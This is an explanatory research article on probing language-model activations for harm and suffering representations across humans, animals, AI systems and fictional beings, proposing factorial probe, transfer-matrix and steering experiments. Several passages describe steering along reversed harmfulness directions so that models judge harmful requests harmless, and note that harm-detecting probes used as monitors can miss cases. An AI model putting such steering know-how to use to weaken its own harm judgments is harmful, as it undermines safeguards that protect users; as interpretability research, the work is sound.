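# Probing harm and suffering representations across patient categories in network internals

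## What a harm direction is, and what it means for one to cover every patient

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and it turns whatever it reads into long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers go along with pain, distress or injury in the text. Suppose the model reads four passages: a nurse scalds her arm on a steriliser, a pig scalds its flank on a steam pipe, a user torments a chatbot for an hour, and a character in a novel scalds her arm. Does the same pattern get stronger each time?

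The patient, as in moral philosophy, is the being who comes to harm, and the patient categories here are humans, animals, AI systems and fictional beings. A signal is patient-general if it works in the same way for every category tested. One reason to doubt that any signal is patient-general is that models learn mostly from text written by people, which describes the suffering of different patients in different contexts. A pig's pain, unlike a nurse's, often appears alongside vets, farms and recipes, while chatbots suffer mostly in science fiction. A chatbot also can't be scalded, so the example changes the kind of harm as well as the kind of patient.

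### Reading and changing a model's internals

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. Each layer adds the outputs of attention and a small feed-forward network to this vector, which is called the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "it" can contain the information that the pig got burned ten words earlier.

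A direction is a vector in the same space. The commonest recipe takes the mean activation over texts with some property and subtracts the mean over matched texts without it:

v = mean(h over harm texts) − mean(h over control texts)

where h is the activation. The result is a difference-in-means direction, and if the two sets differ in whether a patient comes to harm, v is a harm direction. The dot product of v with the activation from a new text gives that text a score. To compare two directions researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

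A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. They usually evaluate it by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe can rely on any difference between the two sets of training texts. If every harm text mentions blood and no control text does, a probe with a perfect AUC may be detecting mentions of blood rather than harm.

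A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labelled texts, to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature. A person or another model then labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active and guessing what they have in common.

Scores show only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the stream while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, and watching how the output changes. If α is too large, the output degenerates into repetition or nonsense.

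Ablation instead removes the direction. If h is an activation and u is the unit vector along the direction, the ablated activation is h′ = h − (h·u)u, which has no component along u. Editing the weights so that no layer can write to the direction has a similar effect. If the model then fails at something it could do before, it needed the direction, or at least something that lay along it.

The search for directions of this sort began with wellbeing. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, took an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and kept only the first principal component, the single direction along which the vectors vary most. They used it to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one whose bristles hurt the gums. The picks were correct 73.7% of the time, compared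 with 74.6% for BERT-large, an older model trained on the task's whole dataset. A later paper, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), reports 73.9% for the single component and a best result of 81.84% with 300 components. In both papers, the correct answers came from crowdworkers, who had ranked the scenarios from the standpoint of a typical person in the US. By 2026 the work had moved to the residual stream of chat models and to more particular states. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the main axis among them runs from negative to positive. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a direction for good and bad states in general, and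 Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, built one for pain.

### Four things that go by the name of harm

Pain or suffering is a state of the patient. Tagliabue and colleagues define it broadly enough to include grief and humiliation, but distinguish it from fear, anger and sadness.

Negative valence is broader than pain or suffering. Valence is how good or bad a state or event is, and an event can be bad without a patient, as when a building crumbles. Berg and Kaiser built their direction by contrasting passages of contentment, flow, relief and serenity with passages of distress, frustration, weariness and dread, none of which is bodily pain. How far pain and negative valence overlap inside a model depends heavily on the control texts. Tagliabue and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between pain and negative emotion when they measured both against neutral sentences, but 0.21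 when the controls for the pain direction included fearful and angry sentences. A study that contrasts harmed patients with neutral texts will therefore pick up a lot of general negative valence. Such a direction could respond to both the nurse and the pig simply because both passages are unpleasant, which would be a much weaker finding than a shared representation of suffering.

Request harmfulness is whether a user's request is dangerous to answer. A request for a nerve gas recipe is harmful even if it describes nobody in pain. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for this property at the last token of the user's instruction and showed that it differs even from the direction for refusing. They took harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause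 harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". In Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. If a model represents two such closely related properties separately, it would be rash to assume that it represents request harmfulness and a pig's pain along the same direction.

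Harm in the sense of moral wrongness is a judgment about an act, and it doesn't always coincide with suffering. A kidney stone hurts without anyone having done wrong, and a broken promise may wrong someone who never finds out. Work on this sense of harm often borrows from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a handful of foundations, including care/harm. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes one linear probe per foundation, each trained to distinguish moral sentences on its theme from matched neutral ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the foundations form separable linear axes and that steering along them shifts a model's moral outputs. A care/harm probe might well not respond to the passage about the pig on the steam pipe, since nobody in it did anything wrong.

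Suppose a trainee slaughterman asks a model how to stun a pig. The pig is a patient that may suffer, but the request is lawful and routine, and people disagree about whether the act is wrong. A model could score the text high for pain and low for request harmfulness without contradiction. Evidence that the model recognises dangerous requests on every topic is therefore not evidence of how it represents the pig.

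### Five hypotheses about the nurse and the pig

We write d(nurse) for the direction from passages about unhurt nurses to passages about hurt ones, and define d(pig), d(chatbot) and d(character) the same way. The hypotheses differ on how these directions are related, so they imply different results for three simple tests.

| Hypothesis | Probe trained on nurses, tested on pigs | The nurse tells the story herself, in place of a narrator | The passage contains no words for harm |
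|---|---|---|---|
| One patient-general direction | Works as well as on nurses | No change | Harm still registers |
| Shared component plus category-specific parts | Works, but less well | No change | Harm still registers |
| Separate directions | Chance | No change | Harm still registers, for nurses only |
| Role-indexed direction | Works, if a narrator describes both | Score changes | Harm still registers |
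| Words only | Works, if the passages share their wording | No change if the wording stays | Score falls to that of a control text |

Researchers usually lay out results like those in the first column as a transfer matrix, with a score for each pairing of training and test category.

If there is one patient-general direction, all four vectors point the same way, apart from noise, and steering or ablation along any of them should affect all four patients. Even then, harm to the pig might move the score only half as far as harm to the nurse. An AUC for pigs would not show this difference, because it only compares hurt pigs with unhurt ones.

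Under the mixed hypothesis each vector is a sum, d(pig) = g + s(pig), where g is common to all categories and s is specific to one. If the specific parts have equal length and are at right angles to g and to each other, the cosine between any two categories is |g|² / (|g|² + |s|²). Zhao and colleagues found what looks like a similar pattern among kinds of dangerous request. In the model Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other risks, which under this formula would make the shared part 60% of the squared length. They then steered requests of that kind along reversed harmfulness directions to make the model judge them harmless. The category's own direction succeeded every time, the average direction over all categories 52% of the time, and the direction for political campaigning 32%. But the direction for adult content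 also succeeded every time, so the categories are not equally far apart. This is only an analogy, because the categories are risks rather than patients.

Separate directions would mean that the model learned harm to nurses and harm to pigs as unrelated concepts. The cosine similarities between the directions would be near 0, and a probe would detect harm only in the category it was trained on.

A role-indexed direction depends on the patient's part in the conversation, such as speaker or addressee, and not on species or substrate. The best model for it comes from work on emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, varied the emotion of each independently, and extracted directions from each side's turns. The direction for the current speaker's emotion was much the same whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and so was the direction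 for the other party's emotion. The speaker and other-party directions were nearly orthogonal to each other, and the pattern held when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". Experiments on harm can easily confuse a patient's role with the kind of being it is. The pain axis of Tagliabue and colleagues rises for harm aimed at the model and not for suffering that a user reports, but in those conversations the model is both the only AI and the one about to speak, so either could explain the difference.

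The deflationary hypothesis is that the direction tracks only words, so "scalded" would raise the score in a passage about a nurse, a pig or a pan of milk. This can look the same as a direction that covers every patient. If an experimenter writes all the passages from one template and changes only the noun, a detector for "scalded" will transfer from nurses to pigs without loss. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires passages that describe harm in different words. For emotion, a crude version of the word-only hypothesis already looks wrong. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote vignettes without any emotion words, such as a table laid for two beside a small urn, and probes distinguished them from neutral scenes with an AUC of 1.000 in all six models. Probes for the particular emotion did 1% to 7% worse without emotion words, so they relied partly on wording.

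A direction could also depend on both role and kind, or respond mainly to meaning and partly to vocabulary.

### Representing suffering, giving it weight, being in it

Even a direction that worked perfectly for every patient would be evidence only about what the model represents. A model represents that a pig suffers when its activations hold that information in a form a probe can read, and it judges that the suffering matters when it gives the suffering weight in a choice. A model may represent a pig's pain fully and still give it little weight, for example by recommending the cheaper pen whenever a farmer asks, just as a trapper can know exactly how much a snare hurts and still set it. A model may also have learned a rule against cruelty to animals and apply it while representing little of what the animal goes through.

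*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report from the MATS training programme, distinguishes descriptive representations, such as "this is a maths problem", from evaluative ones, which encode how much the model favours something. It also offers a way to tell them apart. A probe on the open model Gemma-3-27B predicted its preferences among tasks with a correlation of 0.86. When instructions to love or hate cheese, cats and other new topics changed the model's choices, the probe's scores changed with them, at a correlation of 0.95 for the tasks concerned. If the probe had only learned "this is about cheese", its scores would not have changed. Steering had a modest effect, shifting choices between closely matched tasks by about 17%. One could run the same test on harm by keeping a pig's injury fixed and instructing the model to care about pigs or not to. A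 descriptive harm direction should give the same score under both instructions.

Being in a state of suffering is different from representing one. As Tagliabue and colleagues point out, one can represent anybody's pain but have only one's own. When a model reads about the pig and activation along its harm direction rises, the state it represents is the pig's. Whether a model has states of its own that count as suffering is a separate debate, which *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes to make tractable by looking for states that would be valenced experiences if the AI were conscious. Probes and steering do not establish whether the AI is conscious. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traces choices between pain and pleasure inside a model, stresses that its data are compatible with explanations that involve no experience, and Sofroniew and colleagues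 say their emotion vectors do not imply any subjective experience in the model.

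## How to test for a shared direction across patient categories

No published experiment seems to have trained a harm probe on one kind of patient and tested it on the others, so the design below is a proposal. Its main parts come from studies of other topics, such as truth, grammar and dangerous requests. The example sentences, the damaged objects, the grouping of events into blocks and the toy calculations are new and have not been tried on any model.

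### Crossing patients with harm

A factorial design varies two or more factors independently and uses every combination of them. Here the factors are the patient's category and whether the patient is harmed. The smallest version has four texts, in which a falling branch hits a nurse, misses a nurse, hits a pig, or misses a pig. Subtracting the "misses" activations from the "hits" activations for each patient cancels whatever the pig texts share merely because they are about pigs. Comparing hurt pigs with unhurt nurses would mix the effect of harm with the difference between pigs and nurses.

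*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) applies this layout to three small language models, with factors such as the attributes of two entities or the grammatical number of two words. Each group of texts keeps the context fixed and varies two factors in all four combinations. Crossing the attributes with two roles in the query gives eight conditions, which separate what stays the same across roles from what changes with the query. A harm study needs a similar third factor, because it could detect a direction that depends on the patient's role only if the pig or the chatbot is described in some texts and addressed or speaking in others.

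It is hard to find events that suit every patient. A branch can hit a nurse, a pig, a delivery robot or a car, but a chatbot has no body. A user can insult a nurse or a chatbot, but a pig won't understand the insult. The practical solution is to write two sets of events, one physical and one social, and to include humans in both. Comparing the human directions from the two sets then shows how much the direction changes with the kind of event when the patient stays the same. If the directions for a nurse being physically harmed and a nurse being insulted have a cosine of only 0.4, then a cosine of 0.4 between the directions for a pig hit by a branch and an insulted chatbot may reflect only the difference in events.

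Fictional beings overlap with the other categories. A nurse in a novel is still a human, and novels also contain pigs, robots and dragons. Treating fiction as a separate factor is cleaner, with each sentence appearing once as a news report and once as a passage from a novel. The results can still show the fictional nurse in her own row, next to the real one.

Both blocks also need objects that can be damaged but aren't patients, such as a car that the branch dents or a parking meter that somebody shouts at. If activation along a direction rises for the nurse, the pig and the car, the direction tracks damage or bad events in general. An abandoned car is better, because a dent in a family car may suggest an upset owner.

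Tagliabue and colleagues also tried to separate injury from pain, but they used 100 sentences about people who don't feel their injuries rather than an object that can't feel, like the dented car. On their pain direction, painful sentences scored about +0.7 to +0.9 in standardised units and the numb ones about −0.4 to +0.3. In all 25 models, the numb sentences scored below the painful ones and above every other control, so the direction responds slightly to injury as well as to pain.

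A probe could separate the two versions of a sentence by the words "hit" and "missed" alone. One remedy is to use the same words in both versions. "The branch missed the fence and hit the pig" has exactly the same words as "The branch missed the pig and hit the fence", so a detector that only registers which words occur cannot tell them apart. Half the pairs should mention the hit before the miss, so that the position of "pig" doesn't reveal whether it was hit, and all should close with the same neutral sentence ("It was a Tuesday"), so that the final tokens match. Tagliabue and colleagues likewise wrote two sets of sentences, one from a rigid template in which only one or two key words change (S1) and one in freer, natural language (S2). A further check is to compare the probe with classifiers that use only the words.

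The unharmed texts matter as much as the harmed ones. A difference in means can encode topic, style or length if the two sets aren't balanced on them (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 2026). Controls that are too easy to tell apart from the harmed texts can also hide a real difference between groups. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in English on other languages. Transfer got worse for languages with fewer resources when the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones, but easy harmless prompts hid this. For a text about an injured pig, a good control is an alarming passage about a pig that escapes unhurt.

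### One direction for each category

With the texts in place, each patient category p gets its own difference-in-means direction d(p), the mean over its harmed texts minus the mean over its unharmed ones. The experimenter compares two categories by cosine similarity:

cos(d(p), d(q)) = d(p)·d(q) / (|d(p)| |d(q)|)

The activations have to come from the same token position in every text, and the choice of position can affect the result. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions, taken from the last token of the chat template, were more alike across risk categories than harmfulness directions, taken from the end of the user's instruction. By the end of the template, the model is close to giving the same sort of answer to all harmful requests. Similarly, if it is about to express sympathy for both the nurse and the pig, activations from the end of the template could make the two harms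 look more alike than they are. Also comparing activations from the end of the passage would expose this.

Sampling noise has the opposite effect and makes related harms look less alike. Suppose the true difference has squared length s and noise adds squared length n to each estimate. Two estimates of the same direction from different samples of texts will then have a cosine of about s / (s + n), which is 0.5 when noise and signal are equally long. Splitting the nurse texts into halves and comparing their directions gives a realistic ceiling for the cosine between the nurse and pig directions. If the nurse halves agree at 0.7, a cosine of 0.65 between one half and an equally large set of pig texts is close to that ceiling.

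### Why a cosine depends on the baseline

Suppose that somebody skips the unhurt pigs and measures hurt nurses and hurt pigs against the same neutral sentences about trains. Call the three mean activations a (nurses), b (pigs) and n (trains). Let each have length 1 and let all three stand at right angles, so that hurt nurses and hurt pigs have nothing in common. Then

(a − n)·(b − n) = a·b − a·n − n·b + n·n = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

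Each difference vector has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. The two directions agree only in pointing away from trains.

A different baseline produces the opposite error. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures a concept from the mean of all the class means, rather than from one neutral class, because this makes the estimate more stable. For the same three points, this method gives a cosine of −1/2 between a − m and b − m, where m = (a + b + n)/3. Giving each category its own baseline avoids both errors. We subtract the mean for unhurt nurses from the mean for hurt nurses, and do the same for pigs. If the four means are at right angles to each other, the cosine is then 0, which is correct for unrelated harms. This is the strongest reason to use a full set of unharmed texts for each patient.

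The two cosines between pain and negative emotion that Tagliabue and colleagues reported, given earlier, are an example. They got 0.21 when they built the negative-emotion direction, like the fear direction, against neutral sentences only. They got 0.77 when they repeated the comparison on 23 of the 25 models with a common baseline for all directions.

| Baseline | Pain (S2) with fear | Pain (S2) with negative emotion | The two pain versions (S1 with S2) |
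|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled controls for pain, neutral sentences for the rest | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Neutral sentences for all | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Pooled controls for all | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

None of these rows gives the true similarity. The original recipe includes fearful sentences among its controls, so it subtracts much of what pain shares with fear. Tagliabue and colleagues say the low figures come partly from this construction. The neutral baseline restores the shared part, but it also adds an overlap of the kind in the toy example. A cosine of 0.5 between harm to humans and harm to animals is hard to interpret without knowing what was subtracted from each.

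### What the transfer matrix can prove

The next step is to fill the transfer matrix with AUCs, using one row per training category and one column per test category. If the branch story about the nurse is in the training set, the branch story about the pig cannot be in the test set, because the probe might otherwise detect the event. The diagonal cells, where the training and test categories match, also need test events that are absent from the training set.

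*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* fits each probe on English alone and chooses the layer by its cross-validated English score. The score has to come from held-out prompts because, with 450 prompts and more than 3,000 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any two sets it was trained on, which makes its training score uninformative. A patient study should follow the same rule. If it tests whether a probe transfers from nurses to pigs, it should fit the probe and choose the layer using only the nurse prompts.

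The most thorough example of such a matrix concerns truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) wrote true and false statements of five types, including facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one type worked well on the other four, but reached only about 0.55 on lies that the model told to agree with a user and on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the data did well on all of these. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer, and that specific directions can exist even when probes transfer well.

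Some arithmetic shows why good transfer proves so little. In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a textbook formula that holds when the two groups are equally large and their scores are normally distributed:

AUC = Φ(s/√2)

Here s is the gap between the mean scores of the two groups, divided by the spread within them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the noise has a spread of 1 in every direction and the means for hurt and unhurt pigs are 3 apart. A probe along the line between those means, the pig direction, has s = 3 and an AUC of about 0.98. A nurse probe at 60 degrees to the pig direction, a cosine of 0.5, has s = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on the same pig data, and its AUC is still about 0.86.

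Three quarters of the squared length of the nurse direction is at right angles to the pig direction, yet most readers of a results table would take a score of 0.86 as evidence of a shared representation. The score becomes more misleading as the gap between the two groups widens. In the toy model, with a gap of 20, a direction at a cosine of only 0.1 would score 0.92, and the corresponding gap was above 20 in every task of the follow-up study.

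High transfer between different directions also occurs in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models and applied them to two successors of each, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. The AUC stayed about the same, although the direction in the successors had turned by up to 35 degrees. In the toy model with a gap of 3, a turn of 35 degrees lowers the AUC by only about 0.02. The paper compares models rather than patients, but the geometry is the same. It also found that a decision threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another, which AUC doesn't measure. A monitor whose threshold was set on examples of hurt nurses could miss every hurt pig despite an AUC of 0.98, if all the pig scores are below that threshold.

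A cell of 0.86 could also mean that harm to pigs lies along exactly the nurse direction but is half as strong. The gap would then be 1.5 for any probe, including one trained on pigs, so the pig-on-pig cell would also be 0.86. If the direction were different instead, the pig-on-pig cell would be 0.98. Each cell should therefore be compared with the diagonal cell of its own column, which is the score of a probe trained on the category under test. Comparing along the row would confuse a change of direction with a weaker signal.

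Poor transfer can also mislead, because a probe can transfer badly even when a shared direction exists. Under the mixed hypothesis, with all parts at right angles as before, if the common part g has length 1 and each specific part has length √8, then every harm direction has length 3. A probe trained on nurses has a cosine of 1/9 with the pig direction and an AUC of 0.59 on pigs, barely above chance. A probe along g alone would reach 0.76 on every category. The nurse probe misses most of g because the specific part separates the nurse texts much better than g does.

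A single probe trained on all four categories can score well in each of them even if there is no shared direction g, although this approach worked in the truth study. If four harm directions of length 3 are orthogonal, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each and scores 0.86 in every category. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility for truth, that the general direction is a superposition of specific ones. Leaving one category out of training tests for this. A probe trained on humans, AI systems and fictional beings and tested on animals scores 0.5 if the four directions are unrelated, and more if they have a part in common. This test matters more than any pairwise cell and requires only a few more probes.

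Why did the ordinary cosine predict transfer so poorly in the truth data? The activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. The other dimensions enter an ordinary cosine without affecting any score. A weighted version counts each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

cosΣ(u, v) = u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of those activations. For the truth probes it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUC, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the follow-up, which covered 24 datasets from three domains, the weighted cosine never explained less than 93%, while the ordinary one fell as low as 6%. When the reference direction was a difference in means, the figure for the weighted cosine dropped to 79%. The weighted cosine therefore suits trained probes better than it suits d(p), and a study of patients would do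 well to report both kinds of direction.

Researchers should run the matrix on both the base and chat versions of a model. In Ying and colleagues' truth study, probes trained on ordinary truths and tested on lies told to agree with the user scored 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Chat training had made the model's representations of the two kinds of truth less similar. It also teaches a model what to write about itself and other AI systems, so the AI row is the patient category most likely to change between versions.

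### Separating the shared part from the specific parts

The factorial design allows a direct measure of how far harm depends on the patient. Write M(p, c) for the mean activation over texts with patient category p in condition c, harmed or unharmed. Then

M(p, c) = μ + α(p) + β(c) + γ(p, c)

where μ is the overall mean, α(p) what the texts about p have in common, β(c) what the harmed or unharmed texts have in common, and γ(p, c) the remainder, called the interaction. With two patients the interaction comes down to a difference between differences:

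[M(pig, harmed) − M(pig, unharmed)] − [M(nurse, harmed) − M(nurse, unharmed)] = d(pig) − d(nurse)

With more categories, γ(pig, harmed) is half the difference between d(pig) and the average harm direction. If all categories share one harm direction with equal strength, the interaction is zero. If four categories have orthogonal harm directions of equal length, the interaction accounts for three quarters of the squared length of the harm effect. The interaction is also nonzero when the categories share a direction but the effect is half as strong for the pig as for the nurse. In that case the interaction lies along the shared direction, so it is worth reporting how much of the interaction lies along that direction.

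Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied this decomposition to words. They split the representation of "walk" as a verb into a part for "walk", a part for verbs and an interaction. To handle noise, they divided the texts in two, ran the decomposition on each half, and measured each component's size as the dot product of its two estimates. Noise that differs between the halves cancels on average. Without a step like this, every interaction in a space of several thousand dimensions looks large.

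Their results also give reason to expect some interaction. All six pretrained models showed one, and it grew from layer to layer. It even appeared in small networks trained on an artificial language in which the effects of words and classes were purely additive. Among the networks with a nonlinear activation function, 45% had an interaction distinguishable from zero, compared with the 5% expected by chance, though it was tiny (a median of about 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks). A small but statistically significant interaction between pigs and harm would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats the suffering of pigs differently. The size of the interaction matters more, and is best judged against an interaction of no special interest, such as the one between harm and the patient's profession.

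To study the specific part on its own, one projects out the shared part, just as ablation removes a direction from an activation. If ĝ is the shared harm direction scaled to length 1, the remainder for patient category p is

r(p) = d(p) − (d(p)·ĝ)ĝ

The same formula removes mere damage if the direction for dented cars replaces ĝ. This step can remove too much, because a burned pig is both damaged and suffering, so the matrix should be computed both with and without it. If ĝ comes from the average of the four harm directions, the remainders add up to zero. In that case, if the four category-specific parts are unrelated and equal in length, the remainders will have cosines of −1/3 with one another, which is not evidence of opposition between humans and animals.

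Some categories can also share a direction that others lack. For example, humans and animals might share one that doesn't extend to AI systems. For truth, Ying and colleagues erased the directions that predicted one type of statement and retrained the probes on the rest. The new probes still worked on their own type, but transferred well to some other types and not at all to others. The equivalent test for harm would be to erase the directions that predict harm to humans, retrain a probe on harm to pigs, and check whether it still detects harm to a robot.

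### Testing whether the model uses the direction

The last step is steering. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller model, Llama 8B, along domain-specific and general truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions widened the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. The direction that was best for reading truth across domains was not the best for changing answers, though both effects are small and factual questions favour the directions built from factual statements.

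The experimenter takes a text in which the branch misses the pig, adds the nurse direction to the activations, and asks the model whether the pig got hurt. The experimenter then repeats this with the pig direction, scaled to the same length, for comparison. Running every combination of direction and patient gives a second matrix, with effects in place of AUCs. Each effect should be scored as the change in the log-odds of "yes", because counting flipped answers hits a ceiling. In Zhao and colleagues' work on requests, for example, two quite different directions both succeeded every time. Ablation tests the converse, whether the model can still say which pigs got hurt after the nurse direction is removed. Doses and comparisons with random directions are separate topics.

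If the model answers by choosing a letter, steering may simply make it more likely to choose "A". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) separates the meaning of an answer from its label and its place in the list. It tests each direction and test pair in 108 combinations, made up of six assignments of meanings to labels, three sets of labels and six row orders. It also requires the unsteered model to get at least 80% right under each assignment. A harm study with two possible answers would need far fewer combinations.

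Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that two steering vectors at similar angles to the target direction can have different effects, because the part of each vector that lies off the target may help in one text and hinder in another. They tested this on 100 concepts and conclude that the outcome for a single text can't be predicted from the vectors alone. The nurse direction's failure on one pig passage is therefore weak evidence. Its average effect over many passages is informative, especially when compared with that of random directions that have the same cosine with the pig direction as the nurse direction does. If the nurse direction does no better than those, its effect on the pig passages comes only from its overlap with the pig direction.

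### Shared and specific parts in harmful requests

Researchers have already done much of this for request harmfulness. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each subcategory of harmful request, from racial hate to employment scams. They stacked the 55 directions and measured how many dimensions were needed to account for 95% of their squared length. In all layers but one, a single dimension was enough. That looks like one general harm direction, with very little specific to each subcategory.

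There are reasons not to take this result at face value. Each probe used ten harmful prompts and a safe baseline of ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Even if the 55 harm means were unrelated, subtracting one common baseline of equal length from each would put 51% of the squared length into one dimension. The actual figure is well above that, but any general difference in style between the harmful prompts and Alpaca would also raise it. The probes' accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts to 0.65 on other datasets. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, these were accurate too, so one direction per subcategory didn't hold all the information.

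Park, Jeong and colleagues published a better-controlled study, *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, in September 2026. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts matched in topic and form, such as a plan for growing cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They computed the general harm direction from another 100 pairs drawn from all the categories. They then projected this direction out of each category's direction, using the formula for r(p) above, and steered three chat models with the remainder while the models judged whether a harmless instruction could cause harm.

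If the shared part contained all the harmfulness, the remainders would carry only topic, and steering with them would do nothing. Several remainders did have little or no effect. But the remainder for hate, harassment and violence and the one for adult content made harmless instructions look harmful in all three models, and those for four more categories had smaller effects. The ranking of remainders by effect was similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.89 for harmfulness verdicts, but less so for refusals, at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised the rate of "harmful" verdicts by 60.6 percentage points but induced refusals only 1.0% of the time.

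These correlations compare the order of 11 categories, not the sizes of the effects. Park and colleagues say the sizes are not comparable across models because Qwen needed stronger steering. A patient study could use the same method, but with only four categories the correlation would be weak evidence. There are 24 possible orders, so two models would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24.

Park and colleagues added the remainders at a layer where they are at right angles to the general harm direction. In later layers, the remainders usually raised the activations' alignment with general harm, and by more than random directions at right angles to it did. The later layers had turned a specific signal into a general one. In the same way, a model could represent harm to pigs separately in layer 10 and feed it into a common harm direction by layer 20. Finding a cosine of zero at one layer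 doesn't rule this out, so the test has to compare the directions at every layer.

These studies offer only an analogy for patient categories, because they sort requests by what someone wants to do rather than by who gets hurt. Some of their categories, such as tax planning and partisan commentary, involve no obvious patient, and none of the 55 subcategories concerns animals. A common direction across the requests probably comes from developers training chat models to refuse them all in much the same words, and harm to nurses and harm to pigs may have no similar link. Park and colleagues even kept only those pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. The studies show that a model can have a shared direction and effective specific ones at the same time, and that the methods can find both, but they don't make it more likely that models represent patient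 categories this way.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table applies the design to the five hypotheses about the nurse and the pig. "Works" means that a cell's value is close to that of the diagonal cell in its column. General negative valence would match the top row in every column except the car's, so the design includes the car to tell the two apart.

| Hypothesis | Transfer matrix, with a narrator throughout | Leaving one category out | Interaction of patient and harm | Patient probe on the dented car | Both versions use the same words | Nurse direction added to pig texts |
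|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient-general direction | Works in every cell | Works | Close to zero, or a difference in strength only | Chance | No change | Same effect as the pig direction |
| Shared component plus category-specific parts | Above chance, below the diagonal | Above chance | Moderate, partly at right angles to the shared direction | Chance along the shared part | No change | Weaker effect than the pig direction |
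| Separate directions | Chance off the diagonal | Chance | About three quarters of the harm effect, with four categories | Chance | No change | No effect beyond that of random directions |
| Role-indexed direction | Works, but fails once the patient speaks or is addressed | Works while the role stays the same | Close to zero for category, large for role | Chance | No change | Same effect if both are in the same role |
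| Words only | Works while the wording is shared | Works while the wording is shared | Close to zero | As high as for a patient | Every cell falls to chance | More words for harm, whoever the patient is |

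## Probe evidence on harm to the model and suffering of the user

Of the experiments published so far, the pain axis study by Tagliabue and colleagues comes closest to comparing patient categories. Its main test scores conversations in which a user mistreats the model and conversations in which the user is suffering, but none about animals. The figures below come from the study's third version, dated 31 October 2026, which added several controls to the first version, released in September.

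### Building the pain axis

The core dataset has 200 sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical pain, psychological pain (such as grief), the social pain of being humiliated or left out, the moral injury of having to act against one's own values, and the cognitive pain of staying confused or repeatedly failing. The other five each share one property with pain but don't describe pain: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad states of the world (such as taxes), bodily sensations that don't hurt (such as sunlight on the skin), and neutral statements. Every sentence has a first-person and a third-person version.

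Tagliabue and colleagues ran the sentences through 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. Eleven were base models and 14 had been trained to follow instructions. In the main analyses, each sentence ended with "I feel:", and the activation came from the colon.

The direction v starts as a difference in means, the five pain categories minus the five control categories. A denoising step follows. The researchers take the control sentences alone and find their principal components, the directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which the activations vary most. They keep as many components as it takes to cover 50% of the variance, and remove all of them from v:

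v̂ = v − Σ (uᵢ·v)uᵢ

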